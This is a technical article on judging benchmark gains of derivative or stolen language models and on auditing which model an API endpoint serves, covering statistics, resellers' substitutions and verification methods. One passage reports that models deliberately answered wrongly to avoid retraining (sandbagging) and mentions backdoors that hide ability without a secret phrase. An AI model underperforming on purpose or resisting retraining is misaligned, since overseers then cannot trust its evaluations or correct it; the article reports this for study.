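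The index is too coarse to measure such leads precisely. The 90% range for K2.5 runs from 146.7 to 149.4. According to Globaia, a website that republishes the scores, Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. A comparison is therefore only safe between scores from the same refit. The index also measures general ability, so a large gain in one field might barely move it.

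### Composer 2 in two harnesses

Composer 2's 25-point lead over K2.5 on CursorBench came from Cursor's private test. On public benchmarks, its lead depends on which harness ran the base model:

| Benchmark | Composer 2, Cursor's harness | K2.5, Cursor's harness | K2.5, Moonshot's report | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 8.6 or 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 14.4 or 10.9 |

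SWE-bench Multilingual measures how well a model fixes bugs in software written in several programming languages. Composer 2's result can be read as either a clear advance or no meaningful improvement. Cursor took the less flattering view in its own report, describing the two models' performance on this benchmark as similar. Composer 2 is well ahead on Terminal-Bench in either case.

A Cursor customer who switched from K2.5 to Composer 2 and changed nothing else would see the 8.6-point gain. Composer 2 leads the best published result with the original weights by 0.7 points, which is the fairer measure for a claim to have beaten Moonshot.

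Neither figure isolates the effect of the new weights. Cursor had trained Composer 2 in its own harness, which K2.5 hadn't been trained to use. Four outside models have SWE-bench Multilingual scores from both Cursor and their developers, and all four scored lower in Cursor's harness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 lost 2.0 and 2.4 points, GLM-5 lost 6.4 and K2.5 lost 7.9. The instructions may be part of the reason, since Cursor only asked each model to solve the issue and didn't tell it to write or run tests.

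To separate the effect of the weights from that of the harness, a tester would have to run both models in both harnesses. The missing result is Composer 2's score in Moonshot's harness. A score of 80 would mean the new weights are better in both settings, while 66 would mean Cursor had mostly fitted the model to its own software. Outsiders can't easily run this test. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, Cursor offers the successor, Composer 2.5, only inside its own products.

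The harness sometimes hardly affects the score, but a tester can't know this without trying more than one. Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, according to figures from Moonshot that SemiAnalysis collected.

The companies have also overtaken each other repeatedly. The table gives each company's own scores. K2.6's come from Moonshot's Kimi website, and Composer 2.5's come from a Cursor product page.

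| Release (2026) | Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| 19 March | Composer 2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| 18 May | Composer 2.5 | 79.8 | 69.3 |

Composer 2 had the higher scores for 32 days. Moonshot had probably finished much of the work on K2.6 before Composer 2 came out, so Composer 2 may never have been better than Moonshot's best internal model.

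Scores published after May are hard to compare. In June, Moonshot released a programming model, K2.7 Code, with results on only six benchmarks, and it did not rerun broader tests such as SWE-bench Verified, as SemiAnalysis notes. For K3, Moonshot reported results on a newer version of Terminal-Bench.

### Is a three-point difference real?

Suppose an outsider's model solves 61% of 500 tasks and the original solves 58%. The simplest way to judge the difference treats the two scores as if they came from separate tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* gives the formulas (2025). The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is then

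$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{500} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{500}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

By convention, a difference counts as established when it is at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero. This one is less than one standard error from zero.

A paired comparison uses the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. Suppose the results were:

| | Original solves it | Original fails |
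|---|---|---|
| **New model solves it** | 260 | 45 |
| **New model fails** | 30 | 165 |

The 425 tasks on which the models agree reveal nothing about which is better. They disagree on 75 tasks, or 15%, and the new model wins 45 of those. With $b = 45$ wins, $c = 30$ losses and $n = 500$ tasks, the difference is $d = (b-c)/n = 0.03$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n - d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.0009}{500}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

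Pairing almost halves the uncertainty without any extra runs. The 95% interval for the difference is $3 \pm 1.96 \times 1.73$, or from −0.4 to 6.4 points. It includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that the new model is better. McNemar's test, one of the methods in the software library *evalci* (2026), uses only the 75 disagreements. A fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 45 to 30 about 11% of the time.

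The result is close enough that the verdict depends on the rules of the test. It would just pass if the outsider had decided in advance to look only for an improvement and to accept a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. This is a good reason to fix the rules before running the test.

A larger test would be more convincing. To have an 80% chance of establishing a true 3-point difference (80% power, in statistical terms), the outsider would need

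$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.1491}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}300 \text{ tasks}$$

The 500-task test has a power of only about 41%, so it would miss a real 3-point improvement more often than it found one.

Running each task several times and averaging the results can also make a difference between models easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. In one example, Wang compared two training runs that had started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging results over five successive checkpoints of each run. Averaging removed most of the uncertainty because the noise from the models' answers was about six times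 as large as the noise from the questions.

If the same ratio held in the invented example, running each model three times on every task would cut the standard error from 1.7 points to 1.0. That takes 3,000 runs, slightly more than the 2,600 needed to run each model once on 1,300 tasks, but the outsider doesn't have to find 800 new tasks.

Most published comparisons don't include results for each task. For these, Wang found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single score:

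$$SE(A - B) \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Composer 2's 8.6-point gain is more than three standard errors, while the 0.7-point gain is far below one. Terminal-Bench has just under 90 tasks and a standard error of about 5.3 points, so the gains of 14.4 and 10.9 points are roughly 2.7 and 2.1 standard errors. K2.6's leads over Composer 2 are about one standard error on each benchmark. Moonshot averaged its programming scores over ten runs, which makes them more precise than this rule suggests. Even so, the table of releases is much better evidence that both companies improved quickly than of who was ahead in any one month.

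These formulas treat tasks as independent, but many benchmarks take groups of tasks from the same source. SWE-bench Verified, for example, draws on only 12 software projects, and a model that knows one project well will tend to do well on all the tasks from that project. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations in which questions came in related groups and the true standard error of a single model's score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the one calculated by assuming independence. The effect on the standard error of the difference between two similar models' scores may be smaller, because both models gain from the same easy groups.

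### Testing for "no worse than"

An outsider may only need a copy that is about as good as the original, for instance after compressing a stolen model to fit on cheaper hardware. A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the two models are equal. With 50 tasks, if one model passes and the other fails on 15% of them, the test would usually miss even a 10-point drop.

A noninferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new model. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, describe it for two models that answer the same questions. The tester first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest loss that would not matter in practice. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference $d$ is at least that bad, and tries to reject it:

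$$H_0: d \le -\delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: d > -\delta$$

The new model passes if the whole interval for the difference lies above $-\delta$. In the 61% against 58% example, the interval starts at −0.4 points, so the new model passes with a margin of 1 point. The results on those 500 tasks therefore show that it is at most 1 point worse, even though they don't show that it is better.

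The test needs more tasks when the two models are equally good. Again assuming 15% disagreement, an equally good model needs about 2,900 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points, and about 11,800 with a margin of 1 point. Hong and colleagues require the tester to specify the margin in advance, based on what matters in the application. This prevents the tester from looking at the results and then picking a margin that lets the model pass. A 2-point loss might not matter for drafting emails, but it could matter in an agent that has to get hundreds of steps right in a row.

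### Picking the best of many versions

A training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and the operator will keep the one with the highest score. Part of that score will be due to luck, as in the search for little-known public derivatives.

The size of this bias depends on how similar the checkpoints are. For a true success rate of 60% on 500 tasks, one score has a standard error of 2.2 points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth, so the winner looks about 4 points better than it is. Checkpoints from the same run are usually lucky and unlucky on many of the same tasks, which reduces the bias:

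| Equally good checkpoints | Average excess, independent scores | Average excess, same tasks with 15% disagreement between any two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 4.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 3.1 points |

Even in the milder case, picking the best of 20 checkpoints could produce most of the 3-point lead in the earlier example. An operator can also inflate the lead by trying many prompts, sampling settings, harnesses or benchmarks and reporting only the best result. If two equally good models are compared on ten unrelated benchmarks, the new model has a 22% chance of looking significantly better on at least one.

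The simplest remedy is to keep some tasks out of the selection. The operator chooses the checkpoint, prompt and harness with one set of tasks, then runs the winner and the original on a fresh set and reports only that result. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so if all 20 checkpoints are equally good, the winner's expected lead falls to zero. This stops working if the operator dislikes the result, tries another checkpoint and runs the second set again, because that set has then become part of the selection.

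Without spare tasks, the operator can set a stricter standard using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false result by the number of comparisons. For 20 checkpoints, the usual 5% becomes 0.25%, and a checkpoint would have to beat the original by about 5.2 points on the 500 tasks rather than 3.4.

Mandujano Reyes simulated 2,000 comparisons of four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Ordinary significance tests found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. When six small open-weight models were compared on a real test of knowledge and reasoning, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 did afterwards. The largest gap was between Mistral 7B and the instruction-following version that Mistral had fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned version scored 5.3 points lower,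 so a developer's finished product can be the weaker baseline on some tests.

### Leaked test questions

A model that saw the test questions during training can answer them from memory. If a tenth of the questions leaked and a model that would otherwise score 60% gets all the leaked ones right, its score rises by $0.1 \times (1 - 0.6) = 4$ points. Careful statistics won't reveal this, because the extra points appear in every run.

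Public programming benchmarks are especially exposed to memorization because their tasks and solutions come from open-source projects. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding evidence that frontier models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory, according to Cursor's report on Composer 2. Cursor adds that such benchmarks can hide real differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, close to GPT-5's 74.9%, but on Epoch AI's broader index GPT-5 leads by 7 points, about half a year of progress at the frontier.

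A derivative model inherits whatever its base memorised, so benchmark answers that entered the training data before the two models diverged partly cancel out when their scores are compared. The main risk is the outsider's own training data, which can inflate the copy's score alone. A large new collection of public code may well include the solutions to a public benchmark, even if the outsider never meant to train on them.

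Agents can also look up answers during a test. When Moonshot tested K2.5 with web tools on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked access to Hugging Face, where test sets are often available, according to testing notes reprinted by the hosting company DeepInfra.

Private tasks are the obvious solution, but outsiders can't check the results, as with Cursor's own CursorBench. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 led on CursorBench when every model ran at default settings in Cursor's command-line program, yet placed third on several independent benchmarks. A thief who only wants to know which model to use can write private tasks and trust the results. To convince anyone else, the thief would have to let an independent tester run the model on the tester's own unpublished tasks.

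### Models that underperform when tested

Some models can do better than their test scores suggest. In December 2024, Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test and a document saying that a high score would lead to training that removed their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 gave wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a model is hiding its abilities. In December 2025, a team led by the UK's AI Security Institute described a game in which one group fine-tuned five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and another group could not reliably identify which ones did. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model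 had been hiding its abilities.

Someone who retrains stolen weights could easily overestimate how much they improved the model. If the original underperforms on the first test and a little fine-tuning restores its full ability, the gain looks large, but the developer, who knows how to get full performance from the model, would have had the same ability all along. A developer could cause this deliberately by training the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase.

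Ordinary neglect of the original model has the same effect and is probably far more common. An outsider who spends weeks tuning prompts and settings for the new model, then runs the original once with the defaults, will exaggerate the gain. In a fair test, the original gets the same tuning, including a short round of fine-tuning on examples of the task. If it then performs as well as the new model, most of the outsider's training was unnecessary.

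### Accuracy, speed, cost and safety

One model is strictly better than another only if it is at least as good on everything that matters and better on something. Most comparisons are mixed. By Cursor's figures, for example, Composer 2.5 scores 2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual but more than 13 points lower on Terminal-Bench.

Price further complicates the choice. Composer 2.5 costs $2.50 per million output tokens. Cursor also sells a faster version with the same performance for $15, six times as much, according to The Decoder. The Composer 2 report gives the median cost of a CursorBench task alongside the number of tokens, because a token takes more computing in some models than in others. Cursor can't see how much computing its rivals' models need, so it uses cost as a substitute. Someone running a stolen copy doesn't pay list prices, so the relevant cost is hardware.

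If a program can check the answers, cost per solved task is often the most useful figure. A model that solves 60% of tasks at $1 per attempt costs $1.67 per solved task. One that solves 66% at $3 per attempt costs $4.55. The second model is worth the extra money only for tasks the cheaper one can't solve.

A model can also improve by using fewer tokens for the same work. Moonshot reports that K2.7 Code uses about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than K2.6. On Epoch AI's index, K2.7 Code scores 150.5 and K2.6 scores 151.0, a difference well within the uncertainty. An operator with limited hardware might prefer K2.7 Code even though it is no more capable.

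These comparisons rarely measure safety, and a loss of safety can look like progress. A benchmark that scores every refusal as a failure will give a derivative a higher score for refusing less, even if it has learned nothing. Refusals can also weaken by accident. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and several other institutions found that fine-tuning on harmless data could have this effect. A tester can count refusals separately and measure how often each model complies with harmful requests. A criminal might consider a rise in compliance the main improvement, though a company would probably treat it as a defect.

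Someone who wants to show that a copy is no worse in accuracy, speed, cost and safety has to pass four tests. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, an equally good copy will pass all four only 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). Increasing each test's power to 95% raises that to 81%, but takes about two thirds more tasks.

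## Checking which model a service is running

A benchmark score doesn't show which model produced it. A service can advertise one model and answer with another, usually a cheaper one, and the customer sees only text. This often happens to people who buy access through resellers, and researchers developed most of the methods below for them. A developer who suspects that someone is serving a stolen copy could use the same methods, but nobody has published such a test, so the evidence comes from services that resell closed models or host open-weight ones.

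### The question and the reference

An endpoint is a network address at which a model answers requests. Suppose an endpoint names a certain model. For each prompt $x$, the named model would give answer $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x)$, and the endpoint gives it with probability $Q(y \mid x)$. The tester asks whether, for the prompts that matter,

$$Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$$

A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so the tester has to compare many answers from the endpoint with answers from a trusted reference. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it as the reference. For a closed commercial model, a tester can pay to use the developer's own service. If a secret model were stolen and appeared under a new name, outsiders might notice that it was unfamiliar and unusually good, as they did with Miqu, but they would have nothing to compare it with, because only the developer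 has a reference.

Identifying which model a service is running requires a stricter test than the Kimi Vendor Verifier, because two different models can get the same score on its tasks.

The burden of proof also depends on who is asking. A reseller's customer usually presumes that the service is honest and looks for a difference. A developer who wants to accuse someone of running its model has to show that the endpoint matches that model far better than other models do, and a test that finds no difference isn't enough to show this.

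### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a statistical test that needs only text. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference and the endpoint, and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. If $\bar k_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers, $\bar k_{QQ}$ between two endpoint answers, and $\bar k_{PQ}$ between one of each, the distance between the two sources is

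$$\bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\,\bar k_{PQ}$$

For example, the reference might answer a prompt with "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the endpoint returns "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5, two endpoint answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. The distance is $0.5 + 0.68 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$. It would be zero if the endpoint returned each word as often as the reference does.

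Samples from the same source also differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised, watermarked and otherwise altered versions of a model. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with another, the test caught about three quarters of the swaps within Meta's Llama family and all of the others.

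"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports audits of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, which cost less than $1 each. Eleven endpoints did not match the weights Meta had published. The output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference's, which a lower temperature could explain, so the mismatch doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model.

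The test is therefore too strict for someone who only wants to know whether the service is running the right model. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried it on endpoints that were running the advertised model, but with added role instructions, added reference documents or a different temperature. It raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. They were promoting a rival method, but the result is expected because all of these changes alter the distribution of answers.

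### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

The rival method, KBF, is designed to be unaffected by such changes. Like Gao and colleagues' test, it needs only text from the official service and from the suspect endpoint. It uses questions about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, that one model answers consistently and others often don't. The answers need not be correct, since a model that always gives the same wrong number is just as recognisable as one that gives the right number.

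The audit has three stages:

1. The tester has the reference model propose obscure numerical facts in fields such as chemistry, astronomy and programming. The tester then repeats each question under different settings and keeps those with consistent answers. An optional step removes questions that a cheap model answers in the same way.
2. The tester puts the remaining questions to the reference again and counts how often it contradicts its earlier answers. From this count, the tester calculates $p_0$, an upper limit on the true rate of contradiction, with 99% confidence.
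3. The tester puts the questions to the suspect endpoint. If $k$ of its $n$ usable answers differ from the stored ones, the tester calculates the probability of at least $k$ mismatches at a true rate of $p_0$, and flags the endpoint if this is below 5%.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions, and the model contradicted itself on about three of them (1.3%). The upper limit $p_0$ is then about 4.4%, and an endpoint that answers all 224 questions fails only if it has at least 16 mismatches (7.1%).

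The choice of questions matters. In a comparison of four models, each model repeated its own answers to these borderline questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. Questions about common facts were less useful because the other models usually answered those correctly too. On still more obscure questions, the reference model repeated its own answers less than half the time.

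In the main experiment, with 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 cases where the advertised model had been replaced with one in the same or a lower price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of endpoints running the advertised model, or in a later set of 28 such tests. Auditing an endpoint advertised as GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost about $0.67. Preparing the questions for six other leading models cost $7.07 in total.

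The method is less reliable when the substitute is the better model, because a stronger model can often supply the facts that the weaker one can. It detected 72 of 85 substitutions by a model from a higher price class. An operator could try to hide a stolen frontier model by selling it under the name of a weaker one, and this test might miss it.

The questions also go out of date when the developer changes the official service. After six months, GLM-5's rate of disagreement with its stored answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, so an honest host of the current version would fail the old test. None of nine hosts running quantised (compressed) versions failed, so the test can help check which model a host is running but not whether customers are getting the full precision they paid for. A dishonest host that recognises the questions can also pass by forwarding them to the real model. To make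 this harder, the tester can generate new questions and phrase them like ordinary requests.

### Audits of resold endpoints

Fang and colleagues used KBF to audit 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms, and 7 did not match their reference. Six of the seven were labelled as Claude models and one as GLM-4.7. All the endpoints labelled as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash passed. If every endpoint had served the model on its label, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced at most one or two failures on average.

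Some of the seven failures are more convincing than others. On one platform, the mismatch rates were 47.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43.8% for Sonnet 4.6, within the range that complete substitution produced in the four-model comparison (21% to 56%). Another platform had rates of 19.7% and 13.4%, possibly because it replaced only some of the answers. Two other Opus endpoints were close to the threshold, at 8.2% and 9.0%. Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause in any of these cases would require independent evidence.

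Prices provide some evidence that services substitute other models. Seven platforms sold the same Claude models at a cheap and a more expensive rate. The cheap version of Opus failed on five platforms and the expensive version on one. Average mismatch rates for Opus and Sonnet were about 16% at the cheap rate and 5% to 8% at the expensive one. Genuine copies of the same model probably wouldn't differ this way, though a cheap service could also be using different settings. Across the study's eleven platforms, 12 of 42 endpoints failed, and 10 of those 12 were sold as Claude.

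An earlier audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), found a higher failure rate among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. About 45.8% of the endpoints failed a fingerprint check with a method called LLMmap, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), and one advertised as GPT-5 looked like the small open-weight model GLM-4-9B. When Fang and colleagues adapted LLMmap, it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints, so the 45.8% may include a fair number of false alarms. The audit also used Gao and colleagues' test on three of the resellers, and the results broadly supported those from LLMmap. According to the audit, a pass does not certify a service as faithful, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

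### Services that replace only some answers

A reseller can save money with less risk by replacing only some of the answers. Zhang and colleagues write the result as a mixture:

$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$$

Here $R$ is the substitute's distribution and $\varepsilon$ is the share of requests that go to it. In their method, IRIS, the tester prompts the endpoint for random digits, coin flips or short random strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain numbers or avoiding repeats. The tester first collects labelled strings from the trusted reference and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. A string that looks different enough from the reference's output counts as a "tell".

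The real model also produces a tell now and then. If it does so at rate $a$ and the substitute at rate $q$, the expected rate at the endpoint is

$$f = (1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon q \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \varepsilon = \frac{f-a}{q-a}$$

For example, if $a = 1\%$ and $q = 50\%$, an endpoint with tells in 15.7% of its answers is sending about 30% of requests to the substitute.

Small values of $\varepsilon$ are much harder to detect. Suppose 5% of requests go to a substitute at random. The chance that $n$ requests never reach it is $0.95^n$, so for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the tester needs

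$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

or 59 requests. But meeting the substitute isn't enough if the tester doesn't recognise it. If only half of its answers are tells, just 2.5% of all requests produce a tell from the substitute, and the tester needs 119 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Even that wouldn't justify an accusation if the real model produces tells 1% of the time, because an honest endpoint would then have a 70% chance of producing at least one in 119 answers. To catch a cheating host 95% of the time while wrongly accusing an honest one at most 5% of the time, the tester needs about 380 requests and should flag the endpoint at eight or more tells. These figures assume that the host chooses at random which requests go to the substitute. A host that sends only certain users or topics to the substitute could escape detection.

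Zhang and colleagues show that the required number of requests grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ when the real model almost never produces tells, and as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when the two models are hard to distinguish, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of replaced answers. Halving that share therefore roughly doubles the number of requests in the first case and quadruples it in the second.

IRIS was tested on mixtures of real answers from 17 models. With 80 requests and 30% of answers replaced, it detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. This average covers the 218 of 272 model pairs that were distinct enough to test. Many of the other 54 pairs were close relatives, such as two Qwen3 models. If the tester had prepared for the substitute model, the estimate of $\varepsilon$ was typically within 0.04 of the truth. At a temperature of zero, repeated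 requests add no information because the model keeps giving the same "random" number.

Like Gao and colleagues' test, IRIS can wrongly flag honest hosts. In Fang and colleagues' tests, it flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers of one open-weight model, IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to real differences in quantisation and in the low-level code that runs the model. A customer might want to know about such differences, but they aren't evidence that a provider is running another model. KBF detected partial substitution 95% of the time only when the host replaced at least 22% to 75% of the answers, depending on the pair of models. A second round of questions lowered that threshold to between 15% and 55%.

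### Honest hosts with different settings

Honest hosts choose their own temperatures, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add hidden instructions, and they seldom document these choices. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an endpoint with a family of distributions, one for each legitimate configuration, and treats the endpoint as suspicious only if it fits none of them.

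API-TAIL runs the claimed model on the tester's own machine and measures how surprising each answer from the endpoint is. For the token at position $t$, let $s_t = -\ln p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to that token. Let $H_t$ be the average surprise the model would expect at that position and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. The score of the whole answer is

$$u = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

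An answer from the claimed model should usually score near zero. An answer from another model is more likely to contain tokens to which the claimed model assigns very low probability.

Legitimate settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a partial substitution adds a few very high ones. The tester therefore chooses the one temperature that brings the total of the scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on this count, the tester runs the real model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and takes the highest count among them. In one test of Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200 answers.

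Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they had classified as honest, and the false-positive rate for each was at or below 6.9%. When they left the repetition penalties out of the configurations, the rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. With 200 requests and 10% of answers replaced, the method had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 tests. Gao and colleagues' test had no power under the same strict rules about false alarms.

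The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When Mei and colleagues mixed in long answers from Qwen3.6-27B on its developer's platform, API-TAIL almost never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. When the same older model came from another provider, API-TAIL detected a 10% substitution 69% of the time with 200 requests.

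API-TAIL costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one accelerator, but it requires the weights of the claimed model. Anyone can therefore use it for an open-weight model, but only the developer or someone else with a copy can use it for a closed one.

| Method | What the tester needs | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from the reference and the endpoint | 77% median power against altered models | Flags honest changes of settings |
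| KBF | Text from the reference and the endpoint | 155 of 155 full substitutions caught, no false alarms in 16 tests | Misses small shares of replaced answers and some stronger substitutes |
| IRIS | The same, plus text from likely substitutes to name the culprit | 85% average power with 30% of answers replaced | Closely related models; temperature zero |
| API-TAIL | The claimed model's weights and text from the endpoint | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 tests with 10% replaced | The previous release of the same model |

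None of these tests is secure against an operator determined to cheat. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a weaker model, fine-tuned for the purpose, fooled fingerprinting audits. The tester needs the operator's help to get stronger evidence.

### Hashes and secure hardware

The simplest form of help is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of secret weights without revealing them. Calculating the hash of Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would take 13 minutes at two gigabytes per second.

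A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not that a service is using either of them. The hash also changes if an operator quantises the weights or saves them in another format, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before.

Secure hardware can link the hash to a running service. Some processors keep a program's memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't read or change it. They also provide attestation, a signed record of the software loaded at launch. A customer can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. Nvidia's H100 and B200 accelerators support this, and Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services on such hardware, according to *OTRO* (2026).

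*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how a host can apply this to secret weights. The host runs open-source serving software on the protected machine, and the hardware records which software is running. The software hashes the weights it loads and adds the hash to the signed record. A customer who has checked the public code can then trust the hash without seeing the weights. The customer must also check that the encrypted connection ends inside the protected machine, because otherwise a different machine could be answering.

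Rounding differences between machines don't affect this check, because it compares files instead of answers. The customer has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. The slowdown comes mainly from the encryption. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured no slowdown from attestation itself on a machine already in protected mode, and found that the relative slowdown from that mode shrinks as the accelerator processes more text at once. Moving data between the main processor and the accelerator is an important source of delay, according to research cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

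### Recomputing a sample of answers

A tester who has the weights can also repeat some of the host's calculations. This is harder than it would be if every machine gave exactly the same result. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps matters. With three significant digits, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while $1000 + (4 + 4)$ gives 1010. Accelerators add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one Qwen model, at a temperature of zero, produced 80 different answers.

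*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing only the numbers that rounding affects least. For every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, compressed into 258 bytes. The tester runs the same weights on the finished text and compares the values. Even when the chips and software differed, at most 28 of the 128 values disagreed in rough size. At least 67 disagreed when the host had secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 when it had used a different model. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 disagreements, which perfectly separated honest from dishonest runs in their tests.

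Checking a text is much faster than generating it, because the tester can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model with the help of untrusted computers, reports that TOPLOC checks were up to 100 times as fast as the original generation. The project's validators could also check only a random sample. If a host replaces 5% of its answers and the check detects every replacement it is run on, checking 59 randomly chosen answers gives a 95% chance of catching at least one.

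A host can get around TOPLOC by generating the answer with a model that needs less compute, then running the advertised model over the finished text once to get the right values. These values would prove that the advertised model had processed the text, but not that it had generated it. Ong and colleagues also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, and expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect.

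Karvonen and colleagues close the loophole by checking the choice of each token. Many serving programs make this choice by adding a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and picking the highest total:

$$\text{chosen token} = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the host reveals the seed, the tester can generate the same numbers and predict nearly every token. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between machines running the same model and settings. When a token differs, the tester looks at how far it fell short of the expected one. A gap of 0.01 probably comes from rounding, while a gap of 4 suggests a different model or setting.

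The method distinguished 4-bit from 16-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes took more text. For example, detecting that the model's intermediate results were stored in 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In the standard test of Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between chips were large enough to hide the smallest changes, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

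Without a shared seed, the tester can still request answers at a temperature of zero, which removes random sampling. But a dishonest host could use the real model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A customer can't use either recomputation method on a closed model, because both require the weights. A customer can check a zero-knowledge proof without having the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. The proof is a mathematical certificate that a host performed a particular calculation correctly, with weights that match a published commitment (a kind of hash), and it doesn't reveal the weights.

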